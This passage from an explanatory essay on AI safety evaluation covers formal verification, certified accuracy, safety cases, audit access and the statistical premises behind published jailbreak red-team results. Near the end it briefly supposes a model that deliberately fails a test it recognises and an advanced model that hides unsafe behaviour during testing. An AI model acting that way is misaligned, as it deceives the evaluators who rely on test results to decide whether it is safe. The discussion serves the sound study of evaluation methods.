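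Verification also needs a precise property to prove. "Never report 'clear of conflict' in this region" can be written as inequalities between numbers, but nobody knows how to do that for "never give harmful advice".

### Building the model to satisfy the premise

Developers can also choose a design that guarantees the property a tester needs. To ensure that L is at most 1, they can keep every layer's norm at or below 1 during training.

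This limits what the network can compute. The absolute value of x has L = 1, and two ReLU neurons can compute it as σ(x) + σ(−x). But the product of the norms is 2, because it allows for both neurons responding to the same change, although they are never on at the same time. Reducing the product to 1 by shrinking the weights would halve every output. In 2019, Cem Anil and colleagues proposed avoiding much of this loss by replacing ReLU with a step that sorts the values in each layer.

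Even if an error function has L = 1, certifying it to within 0.01 on 28 × 28 images would take about 10^1,332 tests. A single test is enough only if L is at most 0.02, and a model with an L that small could hardly vary its output.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify around each input. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images for which the verifier α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds, that the answer stays correct however each number in the image changes within the limit.

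| Images and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Classifiers trained only for accuracy get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right, so even the smaller guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by over ten percentage points. Some of the gap between the columns comes from the verifier. A wider network raised ordinary accuracy in the first row to 85.4%, but certified accuracy fell to 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images, some of which may be safe.

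Monotone networks are another option, and a few well-chosen tests can sometimes certify them completely. But a monotone network can't learn that both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. If it uses only ReLU neurons and non-negative weights, its output also can't level off, because each further increase in an input must have at least as much effect as the one before. Other kinds of neuron can avoid this second restriction.

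### Keeping the inputs few

Restricting the inputs can make a complete check possible even when the network is unrestricted. In one set of competition problems, each control system's state consisted of two to six numbers, and the required properties had to hold in every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 problems, finding six proofs and six violations. Such a system can respond only to what those numbers describe, and the proofs don't cover a faulty sensor that reports the wrong numbers.

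A benefits office could do something similar by replacing a free-text assistant with a form. Six questions, each with ten possible answers, give a million combinations, as many as the adding model has. A computer could test them all if someone had written down the correct decision for each. But applicants whose circumstances don't fit the form would lose the help a free-text system might have given.

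Developers can restrict outputs too. If the adding model's software replaces any answer below 0 with 0 and any answer above 1,998 with 1,998, no error can exceed 1,998. This bound holds without any tests of the model, provided that one line of ordinary code is correct. The software could not return a billion for 417 + 586, but it could still return 0.

One compromise is to put a small verified filter in front of a large unverified model. The competition included two sentence filters, one that recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine and one for medical questions. Each has about 4,000 parameters and takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence. The designers defined each region to verify by rewording a sentence in many ways and taking the smallest box that contained the resulting sets of 30 numbers. The two best tools settled all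 1,080 of these problems, finding 418 proofs and 662 violations. Some violations may be harmless, because a box also contains points that no sentence produces. The proofs also don't cover new rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

### Arguing from experience

If nobody can verify or restrict a model in these ways, its developers have to argue for the premise. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case, which states a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them.

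A record of past successes can support the assumptions that testing needs. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, treats networks as black boxes. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if those outputs don't violate it. Its developer assumes that violations are most likely near those extremes, and calls the favourable verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers accepted 204 of these verdicts and penalised the tool on only two problems. This is good evidence for the assumption on similar networks, but 203 of the 204 verdicts concerned networks with five inputs or fewer. Exact verifiers can check many of those networks, so testers often don't need the assumption there.

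Outside auditors often lack the information to assess such arguments. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can't study a system's components separately and may reach misleading conclusions. With access to the weights, auditors could run stronger searches for failures, examine the model's internal activations and retrain a copy to reveal hidden abilities. They also want auditors to see the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests, and suggest that secure facilities, remote access and legal agreements could limit the risk of leaks.

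Most of these uses of the weights improve lower bounds on the worst case by finding more failures, but they don't provide an upper bound for a model too large to verify. More access doesn't always improve a search. In AuditBench, tools that read activations did worse than the best black-box tools. Information about training may be more useful for judging the premise. For example, it could show that the developers trained the model on the test questions, which would undermine any conclusion about other questions.

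### What published safety tests assume

Developers of large language models publish many of their test results in reports called system cards. A single report can contain evidence about the worst case, the failure rate and the chance of a future failure, and each needs its own premise. Anthropic's 2026 tests of its weapons filter, although published in a research paper, show how the three differ:

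| Result | What it supports | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| One attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions | A lower bound on the worst case | The judge was right about the answers |
| Testers found one such attack in 198,000 attempts | A failure rate of at most about 24 per million attempts, with 95% confidence | Attempts are independent, and future ones resemble the testers' |
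| Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours | At most a 16% chance of one in the next 100 hours, with 95% confidence | Every hour has the same chance of success, and attackers match the testers in skill, tools and access |

The last figure rises to 82% for the next 1,000 hours. None of the results gives an upper bound on the worst case. To get one, Anthropic would need evidence that its testers would have found any serious weakness, but outside experts had already broken an earlier version that its testers could not break.

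Tests of what a model can do also need assumptions. A model that answers every question in a chemistry exam correctly could be a table containing only those questions and their answers, unable to answer anything else. A model that fails the exam might have recognised it as a test and given wrong answers, while answering similar questions correctly elsewhere. Neither case is realistic, but ruling them out requires an assumption about how real models work. People who make different assumptions can draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

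This is a reason for evaluators either to limit their conclusions to the inputs they tested or to state the assumption that extends those conclusions to other inputs. They need an assumption to extend them even if there is evidence that models usually generalise well, because a model trained on one set of questions that did well on a second might still do badly on a third.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules for documenting and checking such claims. In its pilot review of ten alignment and AI safety papers, nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

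### Deciding without a certificate

Test results may help justify using a model even if the premise can't be proved. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, but compares testing to clinical trials, which can't include every kind of patient or remove all risk. Well-designed trials still make claims about treatments more reliable and easier to challenge.

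The comparison with drug trials works best for failure rates. A trial can estimate how often a drug causes a side effect, but it can't identify the worst reaction any future patient could have. Being in a trial also doesn't change how a drug works, whereas Navaie warns that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during testing.

Even so, a decision may need only a reasonable estimate of how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, rather than a bound on the worst case. The assessor who was 90% sure that the adding model was perfect could conclude, after 10,000 clean tests, that the next answer had at most about a four-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If a wrong sum costs $100, the expected loss is at most about $0.0004 per use, and almost any benefit would justify using the model. If a wrong sum costs $10 billion, the expected loss could be as high as about $40,000 per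 use.

Navaie argues on similar grounds that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. In the $10 billion case, more tests would help justify the next use, but an assessor would need a better reason to believe the model was perfect before relying on it for a billion uses.
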